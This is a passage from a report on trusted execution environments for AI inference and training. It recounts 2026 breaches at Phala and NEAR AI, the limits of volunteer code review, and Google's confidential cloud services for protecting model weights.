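Some smaller companies sell inference in TEEs, and two of them had serious incidents in late 2026. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that attackers breached a Phala server through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. The server was running in a developer bypass mode, so the TEE wasn't protecting it. Developers use such modes constantly while writing and testing training code, so a weight owner's verifier must recognize a bypass and withhold the key.

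NEAR AI's TEE worked, but the software running inside it was vulnerable. The company ran its models with SGLang, an open-source program that has a route for loading new weights. An attacker can also use this route to run code, and NEAR AI hadn't set the password that should have protected it. Between November 6 and 8, an attacker used a second flaw to reach an administrative route and ran malicious code. Attestation couldn't have prevented this, because the approved software was itself vulnerable.

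This kind of flaw matters more in training than in ordinary inference. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by practicing tasks. The servers that run the practice need new weights repeatedly, so a training cluster can't simply close the route that delivers them.

Publishing NEAR AI's software let volunteers review it, but didn't ensure that anyone found the problem in time. Volunteers at a company called teemoon noted in August that the route had no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy stood between it and outside requests. They missed the flaw in the proxy and didn't notice that the route could run code. Miller describes another case in which four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed a weakness in the encryption of a service called Venice. A weight owner would probably do better to pay reviewers and give them a defined scope, as Google did with NCC.

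### Confidential services that tenants can rent

Google sells some of the same components to its cloud customers. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced in June that Intel's verifier had become generally available for Confidential Space, Google's product for processing data that several parties want to keep from one another. Confidential Space also supports NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, and Google offers its confidential servers for both fine-tuning and inference. In November Google announced a confidential TPU system, 8tx, which EconoTimes' *Google Taps Fifth-Generation AMD EPYC CPUs for Its Confidential TPU 8tx System* (2026) says is mainly for inference and smaller-scale training.

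Confidential Space already protects model weights in one case. Google DeepMind (2026) described in August how an outside evaluator can test a Gemini model without seeing its weights, while Google can't see the evaluator's questions. The arrangement doesn't have to protect the weights from the cloud operator, because Google both owns the weights and runs the cloud.
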